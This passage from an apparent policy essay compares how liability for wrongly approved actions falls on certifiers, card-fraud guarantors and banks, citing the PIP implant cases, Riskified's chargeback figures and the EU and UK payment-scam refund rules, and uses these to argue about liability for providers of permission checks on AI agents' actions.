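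With the manufacturer bankrupt and its insurance limited, TÜV was the obvious party to sue.

### Schmitt and the duty to investigate

Elisabeth Schmitt received PIP implants in Germany in 2008 and had them removed in 2012. She sued TÜV for €40,000, arguing that it would have discovered the fraud if it had looked at PIP's delivery notes and invoices. Those records could have shown that PIP bought too little approved silicone for the thousands of implants it made.

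Germany's Federal Court of Justice asked the EU court what European law required of a notified body. In *Schmitt* (C-219/15, 2017), the EU court ruled that TÜV had no general duty to make unannounced visits, test implants or read the manufacturer's business records. But if there was evidence that a device might not meet the legal requirements, a notified body had to take all necessary steps to find out. The court also held that the purpose of notified bodies' involvement under European law is to protect patients, but left each country to decide when a patient could claim damages from one.

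A rule that demands more investigation when there is more reason for suspicion makes economic sense. Suppose, with invented figures, that a certifier has 200 clients, one of which is cheating and will do $1 million of harm. An unannounced inspection costs $20,000 and has an even chance of exposing a cheat. Inspecting a client is worthwhile only if

p × 0.5 × $1 million > $20,000,

where p is the chance that this client is cheating. That requires p to be above 4 per cent. With no evidence against anyone, p is only 0.5 per cent, so the certifier shouldn't inspect everyone. A tip-off that raises p to 10 per cent makes the inspection clearly worthwhile.

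By the same calculation, the EU court seems too lenient about business records. If comparing a client's purchases with its output costs $500 and also has a 50 per cent chance of exposing a cheat, the check is worthwhile whenever p is above 0.1 per cent. Above that level, the certifier should check every client's records, even without grounds for suspicion.

The ruling also lets a certifier limit its duties by not looking, since one that never opens the invoices will not find the evidence that would oblige it to investigate. The EU has since changed the law to require unannounced inspections of the manufacturer at least once every five years. A provider of AI verdicts could do the equivalent of a records check fairly easily, for instance by comparing an agent's description of a file with the file itself. It shouldn't be able to avoid liability just because it accepted every description without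 checking.

### Two countries, two answers

The Federal Court of Justice dismissed Schmitt's claim in June 2017 because the German courts had found no warning signs that obliged TÜV to investigate further. The same court made such claims easier to bring in 2020, when it held that a notified body can owe damages to patients if it carelessly fails in its duties. In that case, a public health insurer had sued TÜV for the cost of replacing PIP implants. The court sent the case back to a lower court in Nuremberg, which had dismissed it too quickly. TÜV could therefore be liable under German law, but a claimant still has to prove what TÜV should have noticed.

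French courts at first disagreed about whether TÜV was liable. A commercial court in Toulon held it liable in 2013, an appeals court in Aix-en-Provence reversed that ruling in 2015, and the Cour de cassation overturned the reversal in 2018. The Paris Court of Appeal then took over the case and found in May 2021 that TÜV had been negligent. In a separate case in 2017, the Toulon court ordered TÜV to pay about 20,000 women €3,000 each, or €60 million in total, as an advance on compensation. TÜV appealed that order too.

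An advance of €3,000 is less than the €40,000 Schmitt wanted, though French courts can award more once doctors have assessed a woman's injuries. Even so, women with the same implants, approved by the same certifier, have fared very differently depending on where they sued. French public health insurance paid for many removals, so taxpayers bore part of the cost. Sixteen years after the discovery, the women still have no common fund like the one for oil spills. What each can recover depends on her medical records, which court hears her case and what that court thinks TÜV should have noticed.

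### Who should pay for a deceived certifier

TÜV argued that it was a victim of PIP's fraud too. That would be a complete defense if PIP complained that TÜV had approved its implants, but it is a much weaker defense against a patient's claim. The law requires a certifier because a manufacturer's word isn't always good enough, and a check that works only on honest companies gives patients very little protection.

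Some deceptions would get past even a reasonable check. If PIP had forged its invoices, kept a second set of accounts and swapped the silicone at night, TÜV might have missed the fraud despite a diligent inspection. Under fault-based liability, the patient would then have only a claim against a bankrupt company. Provider liability without fault would compensate her, but TÜV would have no realistic way to recover the money from PIP. The worked example's right to reclaim money from a dishonest asker is limited in practice by the asker's remaining assets.

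A compensation fund can handle deceit more sensibly because it doesn't have to settle who is to blame before it pays. The Greek tanker *Agia Zoni II* sank near Piraeus in 2017, and one investigation concluded that people on board had sunk it deliberately. Prosecutors later charged two seamen, the master, a representative of the owner and a representative of a clean-up company. The 1992 Fund had decided that it must compensate innocent victims whatever the cause, and it paid their claims while the case went on. It withheld further money from one of the defendants until the trial ended. It can also try to recover what it paid from anyone found responsible.

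That order also seems right for the customer list, because the people on it shouldn't have to wait while the retailer and the provider argue about who misled whom.

### The case for making gatekeepers liable, and the cost

*Gatekeepers*, a 1986 paper by the legal scholar Reinier Kraakman, set out the conditions for holding certifiers and similar firms responsible. Kraakman defined a gatekeeper as a private party that can prevent wrongdoing by refusing to cooperate with the wrongdoer. A tanker without a class certificate can't get insurance, and an implant without approval can't go on sale in Europe, so a certifier can prevent harm by refusing to certify them.

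Kraakman thought that holding gatekeepers liable was justified only if ordinary penalties fail to deter the wrongdoer and gatekeepers do not already have enough reason to refuse. Gatekeepers must also be able to stop the misconduct reliably, whatever the wrongdoer wants, and detect it at a reasonable cost. The PIP case easily meets the first condition, since the threat of prison or bankruptcy did not deter Mas. The second is harder to judge, because TÜV had a reputation to protect but relied for years on visits that PIP knew about in advance.

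Classification societies can be an unreliable check on ships, because an owner who expects one society to refuse can look for another. The *Erika* had joined RINA only the year before her final voyage, after leaving the French society Bureau Veritas. The big societies now pass on records of unfinished repairs when a ship changes class. Operators of AI agents could switch classifiers much faster than a tanker can change societies. Holding careful providers liable would therefore achieve little if an operator could send a refused request to a careless provider with no assets. To prevent this, providers would need to share refusals, or the law would have to require every provider to hold insurance.

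Assaf Hamdani's objection in *Gatekeeper Liability* (2003) concerns the cost of detection. If a gatekeeper is liable for all the harm its clients do and can't tell the honest ones from the cheats, it has to charge them all for the risk. Some honest clients then leave, like the safest operators in the worked example, while the cheats stay because they pay only an average price.

In the example of the 200 manufacturers, a strictly liable certifier that makes no extra checks expects to pay $5,000 per client. It can cut this to $3,000 by checking every client's records, which costs $500 each and halves the expected harm. Liability has produced better screening, as Kraakman hoped, without a court having to decide which checks the certifier should make. But an honest small manufacturer that earns only $2,000 a year from its implants can't cover a $3,000 fee and has to close. If the certifier were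 liable only for failing to check the records, it would charge $500 and the small manufacturer would survive, but the victims of a cheat that the check missed would get nothing.

A fund could pay those victims without overburdening small manufacturers if it charged each firm in proportion to its sales, as the oil funds charge by volume. Honest firms would be paying for the cheats' victims, but a firm that sells a tenth as many implants as the average would pay only $250 towards the remaining $2,500 of expected harm per client. With the records check, it would pay $750 in all.

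Hamdani worries that gatekeepers will refuse clients as well as raise prices. Under the threshold formula in the worked example, a provider that pays for all the harm but receives only part of the benefit will be too strict. An honest firm with an unusual design, or a shipowner who wants to repair a cracked hull, may look too risky to take on at any acceptable fee. Lord Steyn feared this in the *Nicholas H*. His fear was reasonable, but he had no evidence that classification societies would behave this way. RINA paid €35.8 million over the *Erika* and went on classing ships, which suggests that occasional liability doesn't drive certifiers out of business, though RINA bore only a small part of the loss.

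A limit on liability can reduce the danger of refusal without removing the incentive to be careful. A 2009 EU directive takes this approach to societies that issue certificates for a government. If the government has to pay for an accident that the society negligently caused, it can reclaim the money from the society, but it may limit the society's share to as little as €2 million for property damage. The limit doesn't apply if the society was grossly negligent. Compared with the damage from a large tanker spill, €2 million is almost nothing, so a society could treat it as a cost of doing business. A limit for AI providers should be high enough that a records check costs less than the claims it would prevent.

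## Card fraud screening sold with a guarantee

Some firms that screen online orders for card fraud promise in advance to pay for their mistaken approvals, whereas classification societies and TÜV Rheinland spent years in court over whether they owed anything for theirs. A shop sends each order to the firm's classifier, which approves or declines it within moments, and the firm reimburses the shop if an approved order turns out to be fraudulent. Riskified, an Israeli company, sells this guarantee to shops such as Macy's and SHEIN. Its annual report, *Form 20-F*, has enough figures to work out what false permissions cost the company.

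### From the order to the refund

Suppose a thief uses a stolen card number to order a $200 jacket. The shop passes the details to Riskified, whose models compare hundreds of the order's features with those of past orders and approve it. The shop ships the jacket. A few weeks later the cardholder notices the payment and disputes it with her bank. If the bank rules in her favour, she gets her $200 back from the shop. This forced refund is called a chargeback, and it leaves the shop without the jacket or the money.

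The shop then claims from Riskified. It typically has to give notice within five days of learning about the chargeback, and most contracts allow claims for up to six months after the approval. Riskified credits the shop with the value of the order, usually against future invoices. If someone contests the chargeback and shows that the order was genuine, Riskified gets its money back.

The cardholder is the stranger here, and she doesn't have to prove that anyone was careless or wait while the shop and Riskified argue. Card rules make the shop bear the loss first, and the guarantee then moves it to Riskified by contract. In the worked example, a liable operator could pay the provider for the kind of guarantee that hundreds of shops buy.

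Shops buy the guarantee because they are liable for fraud losses. Riskified warns investors that demand could fall if new laws or card rules moved those losses to someone else. A shop that owed nothing for fraud would have little reason to pay for a guarantee, so giving AI operators immunity would probably stop a similar market from developing.

### What the guarantee leaves out

The guarantee covers fraud. If the jacket is faulty or never arrives, the shop generally pays the resulting chargeback, although Riskified has begun to cover some disputes unrelated to fraud.

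A buyer who dislikes a jacket she ordered may ask her bank for a refund because that is easier than returning it, which the industry calls "friendly fraud". Riskified concedes that it often can't tell such claims from true fraud and may have to pay for them. A scheme that compensates victims without requiring much proof will attract some people who aren't victims, and a fund for harm done by AI agents would have the same problem.

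Shops can mislead the provider too. A guarantee could exclude orders whose details the shop misreported, but the two sides would then argue about the data after every large loss. Riskified relies less on the shop's honesty by connecting directly to the shop's order, payment, delivery and returns systems and gathering many of the facts itself, which few providers in the earlier cases did.

A shop might also tell the truth about every order but send only the ones it finds suspicious. A guarantee priced for average orders would then lose money. Riskified's fee depends partly on the shop's submission rate, along with past fraud, industry and region, so it can charge more to a shop that sends mostly bad risks.

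### What the false permissions cost

Riskified's fee for the guarantee is a percentage of the value of the orders it approves, and it earns nothing on those it declines. It charges a fixed fee per transaction for some services that carry no guarantee.

| | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Orders reviewed, including declined ones | $123.1 billion | $141.2 billion | $155.1 billion |
| Revenue | $297.6 million | $327.5 million | $344.6 million |
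| Chargebacks, after successful disputes | $121.8 million | $131.7 million | $143.2 million |
| Chargebacks as a share of revenue | 40.9% | 40.2% | 41.6% |
| Chargebacks per $100 of orders reviewed | 9.9 cents | 9.3 cents | 9.2 cents |

In 2025, false permissions cost Riskified about 42 per cent of its revenue. That revenue includes products other than the guarantee, which Riskified said on a call about its 2024 results it expected to bring in around $10 million in 2025. Without that money, the share would be about 43 per cent.

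Accounting rules require Riskified to divide its revenue between reviewing orders and guaranteeing them. In 2025 it assigned $202.3 million, roughly three fifths of the total, to the reviews and $142.4 million to the guarantees. The guarantee revenue almost exactly matched what the company paid out.

Riskified presents the steady share of 40 to 42 per cent as evidence that it can control chargebacks. This is weaker evidence of accuracy than it looks, because the company sets its fees according to the fraud it expects. If fraud and fees both doubled, the share would stay the same. Chargebacks per $100 of orders are a better measure, and they fell by about 7 per cent in two years, though they could also fall if Riskified declined more orders or signed up safer shops.

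The guarantee hasn't made Riskified profitable. The company lost $27.6 million in 2025 and has made a loss overall since it began in 2012. Revenue exceeded chargebacks and other direct costs by $178.1 million, but research, sales and administration cost more than that, so paying for false permissions doesn't fully explain the loss.

Riskified can still pay its claims. At the end of 2025 it had $297.6 million in cash, deposits and short-term investments, about twice its chargebacks for the year. The average order it approves is worth less than $200, and it spreads the risk over hundreds of shops and millions of orders. A provider that approves AI agents' actions might find it much harder to pay claims, because one wrongly permitted action could cost far more than a typical order and many claims could arrive together.

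### Why a guarantor would rather decline

Riskified's pricing resembles the fee per approval in the worked example, but its fee is a tiny fraction of the order's value. Assuming it approved 90 per cent of orders by value in 2025, its fee would have averaged about 0.25 per cent of the approved value, or 50 cents on the $200 jacket. If that order is fraudulent, Riskified has to pay the shop $200. Considered alone, the order is worth approving only if the chance of fraud is below 1 in 400.

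The shop would accept much more risk. Suppose it earns a 20 per cent margin, so a genuine order brings in $40 and a fraudulent one costs it $160 in stock. If it bore the losses itself, its average gain would be

(1 – p) × $40 – p × $160 = $40 – p × $200,

where p is the chance of fraud. The gain is positive until p reaches 20 per cent. An order with a 2 per cent chance of fraud would earn the shop $36 on average, but it would cost a guarantor $4 in expected claims for a 50-cent fee.

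Fraud also rewards thieves and wastes cardholders' time, so the best threshold for everyone is probably below the shop's 20 per cent, but it is unlikely to be eighty times lower. A guarantor that earned only this fee and was free to decline any purchase would turn away many honest customers.

Shops deal with this by negotiating a minimum approval rate. Riskified writes these minimums into its contracts and reduces its reported revenue by the adjustments it owes under them. Suppose a shop sends 1,000 orders worth $200 each and the contract requires the provider to approve 950. The provider declines the 50 that look riskiest and approves the rest, including some it expects to lose money on. Its fees come to $475, enough to reimburse two fraudulent orders but not three.

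With the approval rate fixed, the provider can't reduce its losses by declining more orders. It has to get better at choosing which 50 to decline. This is the most useful feature of the arrangement, because it means liability gives the provider a reason to be more accurate. Without a minimum approval rate, liability may only lead the provider to decline more orders.

A guaranteed minimum approval rate would be risky for AI agents. It makes sense when most of a shop's orders are legitimate, but an operator whose agent mostly asked to do harmful things would still have a contractual claim to approvals. Even in card fraud the mix of orders can change quickly, so Riskified lowers a shop's approval rate when it sees riskier orders and raises it when orders look safer. An AI provider would need more freedom to refuse than that, particularly where strangers would bear a loss that a chargeback couldn't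 reverse.

On the same call, Riskified also described sorting orders into groups by features such as payment method and profit margin, and setting a separate threshold for each. By the calculation above, a shop can afford more fraud on high-margin goods, so it makes sense to let more of those orders through.

If an order looks risky but may be genuine, Riskified can ask the buyer for the card's security code or send a one-time password before approving or declining it. This check takes an honest buyer a few seconds and may stop a thief. The retailer's agent could similarly have to meet a condition, such as removing the phone numbers before it sends the customer list.

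### What happens to care and learning

A shop with a full guarantee has little reason to recheck an approved order. If a warehouse worker notices that ten jackets are going to an empty house, the shop would lose a sale by stopping the parcel and usually lose nothing by sending it, because the credit covers the full value of the order with no deductible. A bad record may raise the fee when the contract is renewed, but that is a weak and delayed incentive for the person packing the box.

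Riskified has a much stronger reason to improve, and it finds out about its mistakes quickly. More than 90 per cent of chargebacks arrive within 90 days of the order, and the company uses them to retrain its models and decline similar orders. A classification society may not learn of a mistake until a ship sinks decades later. Providers of AI verdicts would learn more slowly than Riskified when the victim doesn't know that an agent caused the harm. For example, the people on the retailer's customer list might never connect a scam call with a freight quote.

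### The honest shoppers it declines

When an order is wrongly refused, the guarantee pays nothing. The shop loses its $40 margin, and the shopper doesn't get the jacket. The shopper has no contract with Riskified and may never learn why the order failed.

Riskified says its minimum approval rates are typically higher than shops achieve on their own, and that it turns away fewer honest customers. These claims come from the company selling the product, but they are plausible because a provider that approved more orders without becoming more accurate would pay for the extra fraud. A convincing test would compare the same shop's approvals and chargebacks before and after it signed up, and allow for changes in its customers.

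Wrongful refusals are hard to count because an honest order that the classifier declines never leads to a chargeback. The provider knows only that the order looked suspicious. Shops can accept an order that Riskified declined, at their own risk, and this reveals some mistakes. But shops mostly do this for customers they know, so those orders aren't typical.

A random test would work better. Suppose a provider has declined 50,000 orders worth $200 each and then approves 500 of them at random. If 400 are genuine, about 80 per cent of its refusals were wrongful. The other 100, which are fraudulent, would cost it $20,000. A provider that already meets its minimum approval rate has little reason to spend that money, and even less to publish the result. A large shop could demand the test in its contract, or a regulator could require it.

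One mistake by Riskified could also lead several shops to turn away the same shopper. The company links orders across its whole network and holds the purchase histories of more than a billion consumers, which helps it recognise a good customer at a shop she has never used. But if it mistakenly links her to a thief, none of the shops that reject her would have enough information to correct the error.

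### When the bank approves the buyer

3-D Secure is another way to take the loss off the shop. The bank that issued the card checks the buyer's identity during the purchase, for instance by asking for approval in its app. If the bank authenticates the buyer and the purchase turns out to be fraudulent, the bank generally bears the loss, under the card networks' rules rather than a contract with the shop.

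The bank has much the same reason as Riskified to be strict. EU law caps the issuing bank's fee on a consumer credit card payment at 0.3 per cent, or 60 cents on a $200 order. If it considered only that fee, the bank would refuse any order with more than a 0.3 per cent chance of fraud. It also wants to keep its customers and may earn interest from them, so it will probably accept more risk than that. But the shop, which would lose its $40 margin if the bank refused a good order, can't negotiate a minimum approval rate with every bank that issues cards.

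Authentication also makes orders safer, because a thief with only a card number can't open the cardholder's banking app. So a bank might refuse fewer orders overall even if it became stricter at any given level of risk. The theory doesn't predict which effect is larger.

Riskified's products provide some indirect evidence that banks refuse orders they would accept with better information. The company sends extra details about orders to Capital One, Discover and Bank of America to persuade them to authorise more payments, which would be pointless otherwise. In Europe, where the law requires strong authentication for many payments, Riskified sells a service meant to reduce the number of shoppers who abandon their purchases. Demand for this service suggests that authentication itself drives away some honest buyers.

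Both services come from a firm that sells a remedy, and neither shows whether banks became stricter once they had to cover the losses. To find out, researchers would have to compare how often banks refused similar orders before and after that change.

Riskified recommends sending some orders through 3-D Secure so that shops can approve more customers "without taking on additional risk". The bank bears the risk instead. If shops send banks mainly the orders that worry them, a sensible bank will refuse more of what it receives. Permission systems for AI agents could have the same problem if an operator had two classifiers and sent its doubtful requests to the one whose provider paid for mistakes.

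### Purchases that an AI agent makes

Card rules assume that either the cardholder or a thief placed the order. An order placed by an AI agent can fall in between. Suppose a shopper tells her agent to buy a blue jacket for less than $200, and it buys a green one for $260 that she can't return. She gave the agent her card, so this isn't theft in the ordinary sense, but she never agreed to the purchase.

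Google's Agent Payments Protocol, announced in September 2025, has the shopper sign a digital record of what she authorised. She signs for the exact basket if she is present, or for conditions such as the item and the highest price if the agent will buy on its own. A shop or bank can then compare the order with her instructions instead of relying on the agent's description, which makes it easier to verify that the agent's request is honest.

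A signed record is good evidence, but it doesn't by itself determine who pays. If the agent had bought a blue jacket for $190 and the shopper changed her mind, the record would count heavily against her claim. If the record shows that the agent exceeded its limit, someone other than the shopper should bear the loss, but the signature doesn't show how the shop, the bank and the firm behind the agent should divide it.

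The Agentic Commerce Protocol, which OpenAI and the payments company Stripe published in the same month, leaves the shop as the seller, responsible for taking payment and handling returns. An ordinary chargeback would then take the money from the shop first. That protects the shopper, but if the shop delivered exactly what the agent ordered, it should be able to recover the money from the firm that runs the agent, which is better placed to prevent the mistake. A shop that saw the $200 limit and accepted a $260 order anyway would have a weaker claim.

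It is also unclear whether a screening firm's guarantee would cover the green jacket. If the shopper reports the purchase as fraud, the provider may have to pay because it can't distinguish her complaint from a report of real theft. If she says her agent made a mistake, the guarantee may exclude the claim as an ordinary dispute. Who pays could therefore depend on how she words the complaint, so the shop has an interest in her calling it fraud.

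Riskified is working to support several emerging protocols, including one from Google that lets AI agents communicate. Its chief executive, Eido Gal, considers the field fragmented and at an early stage, according to MarketBeat. Riskified may charge higher fees in riskier markets, so a guarantee on agents' orders could cost more if those orders prove riskier. The shop would pay the higher fee, even though the firm that runs the agent has the most control over how it behaves. Unless shops can pass the charge on to that firm, they will have to raise prices for everyone or turn agents away.

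## Bank checks on the payee's name and refunds to fraud victims

A chargeback can reverse a card payment, but a bank transfer is much harder to undo. An instant transfer in euros must reach the payee's account within ten seconds, and a thief can move the money on before the victim notices. EU law therefore makes banks check the payee's name before the customer authorises a transfer, and pay if they get the check wrong. UK law goes further and makes banks refund most people tricked by fraudsters into sending money, even if the banks made no mistake.

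### How the name check works

Under the EU's 2015 payment rules, a bank had carried out a transfer correctly if the money reached the account number its customer gave, even if the account was in a different name from the one the customer entered. If a thief sent a homeowner a copy of her roofer's invoice with a different account number, her bank had no duty to check whether the account was the roofer's.

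The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2024/886* (2024) changed this by adding Article 5c to an older law on euro payments. Banks in the euro area have had to comply since 9 October 2025, and banks in other member states have until 9 July 2027. The check is free for customers and covers both ordinary and instant transfers.

Suppose the homeowner, Anna, owes Bauer Roofing €8,000. She enters the name and the account number, and her bank sends both to the bank that holds the account. That bank compares the name with its own records and replies. Anna's bank has to complete the check before it lets her authorise the payment. There are three possible answers:

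- **Match.** The name fits the account number, and Anna can go ahead.
- **Close match.** The name almost fits, perhaps because of a missing accent or a nickname. Anna's bank shows her the name on the account so that she can decide whether it is the right one.
- **No match.** Anna's bank tells her so and warns that the money might go to someone else. It doesn't have to show her the real name, which would let anyone find out who owns an account by typing in its number.

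The check must not prevent Anna from paying, whatever its result. It leaves the final decision to the person whose money is at risk, unlike a classifier that blocks an AI agent's action.

### Who pays when the answer is wrong

A bank that meets all the requirements of Article 5c owes nothing if the money goes to the wrong person because the account number was wrong. If Anna's bank fails to provide the check properly and the payment goes to the wrong person as a result, the bank must refund her the full amount without delay. If the other bank caused the failure, Anna's bank must still refund her first, but the other bank must then compensate it. The same applies if the failure was caused by a payment initiation service, a firm that starts transfers from a customer's account on her behalf. Any further loss falls under the law that governs the customer's contract.

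These provisions don't mention carelessness, so a bank that wrongly reports a match seems to be liable even if it was careful, which makes this a rare example of provider liability without fault. Close matches may still cause disputes, because the regulation doesn't define how close they have to be and leaves the industry to develop common standards.

Suppose a thief has altered the roofer's invoice, and the account number belongs to an accomplice, Kurt Maier. Because of a software fault, Maier's bank reports that the name "Bauer Roofing" matches the account. Anna authorises the payment, and Maier withdraws the money. Anna's bank refunds her €8,000 and claims the same sum from Maier's bank, which can try to recover it from Maier. If Maier's bank can't pay, Anna's bank bears the loss. If the real roofer charges Anna €150 for paying late, Article 5c doesn't guarantee that she gets it back,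 and she would have to rely on her contract with the bank.

Small changes to the facts lead to different results:

| What happened | Who bears the €8,000 if nobody can recover it from Maier |
|---|---|
| Maier's bank wrongly reported a match | Maier's bank, after Anna's bank has refunded her |
| Maier's bank reported no match, but Anna's bank showed her a match | Anna's bank |
| Anna's bank didn't offer the check | Anna's bank |
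| Anna's bank warned her of no match, and she paid anyway | Anna |
| Anna's bank showed her the name "Kurt Bauer" as a close match, and she paid anyway | Anna |
| The thief told Anna to pay Kurt Maier, and the check correctly reported a match | Anna |

Article 5c deals with ignored warnings indirectly, by freeing a bank that performed the check correctly from liability and requiring banks to tell customers how ignoring a warning affects their right to a refund. A company that submits payments in batches can opt out of the check. If a retailer's AI agent paid suppliers this way, the retailer might opt out to avoid interruptions, but it would probably bear the loss from an altered invoice.

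In the last row of the table, the check gives a correct answer but doesn't stop the fraud. It establishes only that the name and the account number belong together, so a thief can get past it by persuading Anna to type the accomplice's real name. Provider liability can't help her, because the provider answered correctly. A permission check for AI agents could have the same gap. A provider that confirmed only that a freight broker was a registered company might be right every time and never owe anything for a leaked customer list.

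Like other providers that pay only for false permissions, banks have a reason to be strict and report no match when they are unsure. Because banks can't use the check to block the payment, a false warning does less damage than a wrongful refusal would. But customers who see many false warnings will learn to ignore them, and they will bear the loss when they ignore a correct one. Regulators may not notice the false warnings, because the amended law requires banks to report their charges and how often they reject payments under sanctions rules, but not how often their name checks are wrong.

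### The UK's refund rule

British banks have a name check called Confirmation of Payee, which the largest groups introduced from 2020. People still lost £460 million in 2023 to authorised push payment (APP) scams, in which a fraudster deceives the victim into sending a transfer. Many large banks had signed a voluntary code on refunds. They returned 68 per cent of what their customers lost that year, while most of the firms outside the code returned 17 per cent, according to Frontier Economics' *Independent Evaluation of APP Scam Policies* (2026), which the Payment Systems Regulator (PSR) commissioned.

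The PSR made refunds mandatory from 7 October 2024 for transfers through Faster Payments, the system that carries most everyday transfers, and the Bank of England introduced similar requirements for the high-value system, CHAPS. The main terms are:

- The victim's bank must usually pay the refund within five business days, and the bank that received the money bears half the cost.
- Banks don't have to refund more than £85,000 per claim.
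- The victim's bank may deduct an excess (a deductible) of up to £100.
- It may refuse a customer who was grossly negligent in failing to heed warnings, report the scam promptly, answer the bank's questions or agree to police involvement.

The bank can't apply the excess or the negligence exception to a vulnerable customer if the vulnerability made it materially harder for them to protect themselves. The rule covers individuals, very small businesses and charities. It excludes international payments, payments to cryptocurrency exchanges, most transfers between a customer's own accounts, and ordinary disputes about goods or services.

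If a customer loses £5,000 and her bank waives the excess, the two banks each pay £2,500. If she loses £100,000, the banks have to refund only £85,000, although some choose to pay more.

The split gives the receiving bank a reason to look for "mule" accounts, which criminals use to collect and move stolen money. Before the rule, receiving banks generally paid nothing. But the receiving bank still bears only half the loss, so it gets only half the savings from its checks. Suppose closer checks on new accounts would cost it £300 and prevent £400 of expected losses. The checks are worth making, but the bank would save only £200, so it wouldn't pay for them unless it had another reason to or the sending banks contributed.

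### How much victims get back

The PSR (2026) reports that banks refunded £316 million between October 2024 and March 2026, or 88 per cent of the money lost. They closed 82 per cent of claims within five business days. Plenitude Consulting's *PSR Publishes Q1 2026 APP Scams Reimbursement Dashboard* (2026) adds that refunds reached £72.6 million in the first quarter of 2026, the most in any quarter so far.

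The 88 per cent overstates the share of losses refunded to scam victims as a whole, because it leaves out claims that fall outside the rule. Frontier Economics gives a better measure of what changed by comparing refunds with all confirmed losses on UK transfers, including many that the rule doesn't cover. It found that the share refunded rose from 54 per cent before the rule to 65 per cent after it, an increase worth about £39 million a year to victims.

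How much a victim recovers still depends heavily on the bank. After the rule took effect, the share refunded ranged from 48 to 94 per cent among firms that had followed the voluntary code, and from 21 to 45 per cent among the others. Some of this gap arises because records are inconsistent and because some firms' customers lose more money to scams the rule doesn't cover. But the firms also apply the rule differently. One refused more than a quarter of its claims because the customer hadn't been careful enough, while others never used that exception.

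### Whether the rule reduced fraud

Frontier Economics estimates that losses were about 21 per cent lower in the rule's first year than in 2023, a fall of £73 million a year. Losses per £1 million transferred fell from £181 to £116, so a drop in transfers can't explain the whole fall. The number of scam payments fell from about 39,600 a month to 34,700, though it rose again in the spring and summer of 2025, mostly because of smaller scams.

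The banking trade body UK Finance, by contrast, reported an increase in scam claims in 2025. It counts claims when banks close them, whereas Frontier Economics counts scams by the date the victim paid. Investment scams can take 18 months on average to come to light, so many of the claims closed in 2025 probably concerned payments made before the rule. For a fair comparison, the evaluation counted only losses that victims reported within six months, so it can't show whether investment scams have become less common.

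The rule's contribution to the fall is harder to measure, because the rule applied to every bank at once and left no unaffected group for comparison. The evaluators instead compared firms with one another. The five firms that had received the most fraud relative to their payments cut that rate by 52 to 94 per cent, while the five that had received the least cut it by 23 per cent at most, and some not at all. The firms with the most to lose from the new liability therefore improved the most. One firm outside the voluntary code said the rule led its chief executive to review its fraud controls, and called the rule "the main driver behind the investment".

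This pattern is good evidence that the rule had some effect, but it has other possible explanations. Firms with unusually bad figures in one period tend to improve in the next by chance alone, and firms with weak controls had the most room to improve. Confirmation of Payee also expanded to more firms in October 2023 and again in October 2024, when the refund rule began. The evaluators think that most of Confirmation of Payee's effect came earlier, because the largest banks already used it for about 90 per cent of transactions. But the later expansions may have reached some of the firms whose fraud fell the most.

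The "before" period also covers only nine months, April to December 2023, which is too short to show whether losses were already falling. Frontier Economics argues that without the rule, fraud would have grown as online payments increased and criminals used AI, in which case the rule prevented more than £73 million a year. That is plausible, but the evaluation couldn't measure it.

Some of the fraud may have moved elsewhere. After several stable years, losses on international transfers, which the rule doesn't cover, rose from £21 million in 2023 to £60 million in 2025. Losses on payments to cryptocurrency exchanges rose from about £59 million to £153 million, but they had been growing since early 2023, so the rule can't explain the whole increase.

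These shifts matter because the rule costs banks an extra £44 million to £56 million a year in fraud prevention and claims handling, which leaves a net benefit of £17 million to £29 million. That benefit would grow by £18 million if losses that victims report late fell as much as the others, and shrink by £39 million if the rule caused the entire rise in international fraud. With both adjustments, the result ranges from a loss of £4 million to a gain of £8 million. The £39 million in extra refunds isn't counted, because it moves money from banks to victims without reducing the total loss.

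### Delayed and blocked payments

A bank can reduce fraud by getting better at spotting it or by stopping more payments, and the fall in losses alone doesn't show which it did. Banks improved their account monitoring and bought more outside screening tools, but some also began to hold risky payments while they investigated.

Frontier Economics found that the new controls had made some payments slower or more difficult, mainly for customers who looked vulnerable or were sending money abroad or to cryptocurrency exchanges. Faster Payments kept growing, so the controls haven't driven people away from the system. But that growth is little guide to how many honest payments banks held or refused, since a few thousand wrongful refusals would hardly change the total. Frontier left the harm from these delays out of its cost estimate because it lacked reliable data. Wrongful refusals mostly go unrecorded,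 as with declined card orders.

### What the EU's new regulation adds

The EU is also about to give some scam victims a right to a refund, through its new Payment Services Regulation. The agreed text, which the Council of the EU (2026) circulated in April, covers consumers tricked by someone pretending to be their bank. If the fraudster misuses the bank's phone number, email address, website or app, the bank must refund the full amount unless the customer acted fraudulently or with gross negligence. The customer must report the scam promptly to the bank and the police. Legal 500's *EU PSD3/PSR* (2026) notes that the bank has to prove any fraud or gross negligence.

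The text describes gross negligence as a "significant degree of carelessness", such as keeping a card's security details next to the card, where others can easily find them. Courts should also consider how sophisticated the fraud was, whether the customer had fallen for the same trick before, and whether the bank gave a clear and specific warning. Considering these factors is fairer to victims than treating every ignored warning as gross negligence, particularly if banks issue too many warnings.

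The EU's refund right is much narrower than the UK's in the scams it covers. It excludes investment scams, romance scams and callers who pretend to be police officers, as The Paypers' *PSD3 and PSR clear ECON, fraud rules due from late 2028* (2026) points out. A British victim of a domestic romance scam can usually recover up to £85,000, while a French or German victim would have no right to a refund under the new regulation. The EU's choice has some logic, because a bank can do more to protect its own phone number and website than to find out whether a customer's new partner is real.

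The regulation also extends the name check to all credit transfers, with similar liability for a wrong answer. A bank will have to cooperate with a customer who disputes whether it performed the check correctly, which should help someone like Anna prove that she saw a false match. A bank may treat a mismatch as one sign of fraud, but it can't refuse a payment for that reason alone, which limits how far it can protect itself from liability by turning honest customers away.

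Under the regulation, a company that ignores a notice about a fraudulent advertisement or website it hosts may have to compensate banks for refunds. Phone and messaging companies will have to help fight impersonation, but banks can't claim money from them under the regulation. The UK rule divides the whole cost between banks, and some of Frontier Economics' interviewees objected that it leaves out the online platforms and phone companies where much of the fraud begins.

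The Council adopted its formal position on the regulation in late October 2026. The European Parliament's economic committee then backed it by 45 votes to two, and the full Parliament was provisionally due to vote on 14 December. According to The Paypers, if the regulation is published in early 2027, the refund right would take effect between November 2028 and January 2029, and the wider name check about six months later.

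### Whether refunds make customers careless

The usual objection to refunds is moral hazard, the tendency of people to take less care when someone else bears the loss. Partly for this reason, the EU decided not to give every victim a right to a refund. According to the text that the Council of the EU circulated, such a right would be very costly for banks and might make customers less vigilant.

The reasoning is sound but limited. A small deductible gives people little reason to take precautions, as in the worked example, and the UK excess is at most £100.

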